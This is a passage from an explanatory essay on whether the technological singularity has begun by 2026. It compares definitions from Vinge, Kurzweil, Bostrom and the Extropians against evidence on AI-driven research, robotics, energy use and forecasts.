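To make research ten times as fast in this way, Claude would have to do 90% of the work. The real effect could be larger than this calculation suggests, because Claude also helps people with most of the remaining work and can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for. It could also be smaller, because experiments still have to wait for computing power.

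Good's argument requires that each improvement in AI bring the next one sooner, not only that AI do a large share of the work. To show that this was happening, someone would have to find that AI systems were taking less and less time to double in ability, and that the extra speed came from the systems themselves rather than from more money and chips. Crowcroft accepts that AI is slowly coming to do most of the work of improving AI, but notes that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint. Programmers have used software to write better software since the first compilers. The loosest meaning on Sandberg's list is self-improving technology, and by that meaning a singularity could have begun long before computers existed.

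Bostrom told Business Insider that AI was showing the "first stirrings" of improving itself, which seems a fair description of Anthropic's figures. Someone who defines the singularity as the whole process could reasonably say it has started, while someone who defines it as the superintelligence at the end could accept the same figures and say it has not.

### How much has life changed?

Altman weakened his own case a month after he made it. In an interview of 23 August, which 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) summarises in Chinese, he admitted that he had overestimated how quickly AI would change the world. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, he thought it would soon overturn the software industry. Three years later, he concluded that he had underestimated the inertia of companies and people, including himself. Although he has OpenAI's coding agent, he still clicks through his email, copies and pastes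 text, and maintains a to-do list as he has for twenty years.

This matters most for Kurzweil's 2005 definition, which is about human life. Transpolitica quotes him as expecting changes ranging from our business models to "the cycle of human life, including death itself". AI has begun to change business models, but people still age and die much as they did in 2005. Marcus says some employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly started hiring again.

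Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a biography of Hassabis, says in an interview in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* that the best AI systems are improving extraordinarily quickly, but that companies will take a while to work out how to use them. People could therefore disagree about whether the singularity is under way, depending on whether they measure change by the systems themselves or by how much offices and hospitals have changed.

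The same newsletter also describes a scenario called AI 2040, in which the economy grows by 50% in 2032 and then by an average of 100% a year until 2037, while employment falls to 12%. The world economy currently grows by about 3% a year. The newsletter's author finds the scenario's economics absurd, but if anything like it happened, Kurzweil's definition would be easy to apply.

### Control over matter

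AI has advanced much less in handling matter than in mathematics. In the debate that Patel hosted, the researcher Ege Erdil forecast that by 2027 AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Altman had predicted in 2025 that robots doing physical work would be common by 2027. Hassabis told Semafor that AGI would have to understand the physical world, and that video-generating models might be the key to general-purpose robots.

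Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, a machine that could build things atom by atom. The world in 2026 therefore partly resembles Bostrom's second case, in which machine intelligence arrives before nanotechnology, except that the machines are not yet superintelligent.

People are reorganising a good deal of matter *for* AI. Altman said that building computing facilities, which involves chip factories, power supplies and finance, was fast becoming one of the most expensive infrastructure projects in history. But human workers and investors still do most of this, so it isn't yet the feedback loop Davidson and colleagues describe, in which robots build the factories.

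The second grade of godlike technology is much further away. The world uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power. A swarm of collectors that delivered a third of the Sun's output would supply about 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts, or six trillion times as much, which is between 42 and 43 doublings. Reaching that level would take about 1,500 years if energy use grew by 2% a year, or about 43 years if it doubled every year, like the economy in the AI 2040 scenario.

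Hassabis has said that AGI will let people colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030" (Wilkins, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*). He may have meant only that the effort could begin then. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, travels at about 17 kilometres per second and would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. Hassabis presents colonisation as an expected result of AGI. Anyone who instead makes it the defining feature of the singularity should say that the singularity has not begun, even if AI proves every open conjecture in mathematics.

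Transcension has not begun either, because people have neither become something unknowable nor been replaced by it. Crowcroft suspects that some of the excitement comes from confusing recent AI progress with the older hope of copying human minds into computers, which he calls "total gibberish right now". As far as anyone can tell, no physicist has made a universe.

### What people can foresee and when progress peaks

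Altman's 2025 blog post also predicted that AI systems would produce new scientific insights by 2026, and they have. A correct forecast one year ahead suggests that the prediction horizon is still more than a year away, but a single success is weak evidence. Kokotajlo and Erdil are both well informed, yet their forecasts for 2027 range from superintelligence to robots that can do the laundry. To show that the horizon was approaching, someone would have to collect many forecasts and find that people could predict less and less far ahead.

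Vinge's milder 1998 claim, that progress would become harder to understand, has more support. Reading 17 million lines of proof at one line a second would take more than six months without sleep. Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the surrounding mathematics. Mathematicians may come to understand the proof, as chess players learned to follow AlphaZero, but they were certain the result was true before they understood it.

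The Week and Live Science both call the singularity an "inflection point", by which they seem to mean a moment when progress starts to speed up sharply. Sandberg and the Extropians use the term for the moment when progress stops speeding up, so their definition needs the opposite kind of evidence from the others. If Altman had meant the singularity in their sense, "this is the moment" would imply that technology was about to slow down.

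Nobody can identify that moment until progress has been slowing for some time, and even then it might speed up again. Oddly, the definition could also date the singularity to the start of a deliberate slowdown. In September 2026 several AI leaders, including Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for a slower pace of development. Suppose that governments, hoping to prevent a singularity, passed laws in 2027 that slowed development permanently, and that technology never again advanced as quickly. By the Extropians' definition, the singularity would then have happened in 2027.

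### Agreeing about the facts

Two people can agree about everything that happened in 2026, including the Riemann proof, Anthropic's 26%, Altman's to-do list and the absence of assemblers, and still disagree about whether the singularity has begun. This can happen if one defines it as AI beginning to speed up its own development and the other as the creation of a mind that surpasses humans in practically every field. People might also have different reasons for agreeing that it has not begun, if one is waiting for a superhuman mind and the other for a Dyson swarm.

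Altman and Marcus also disagree about some facts, such as how close AI is to matching the best human experts, but the word "singularity" makes it hard to tell which part of their dispute is about facts. One remedy is to divide the subject up, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does by separating intelligence, technology and industrial explosions. In 2026 there is some evidence that an intelligence explosion is beginning and very little evidence of an industrial one, which is more informative than a single yes or no.

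Kokotajlo and Erdil went further and estimated the probability that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20%, and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed on more than he had thought, and neither considered the difference between their estimates very large.
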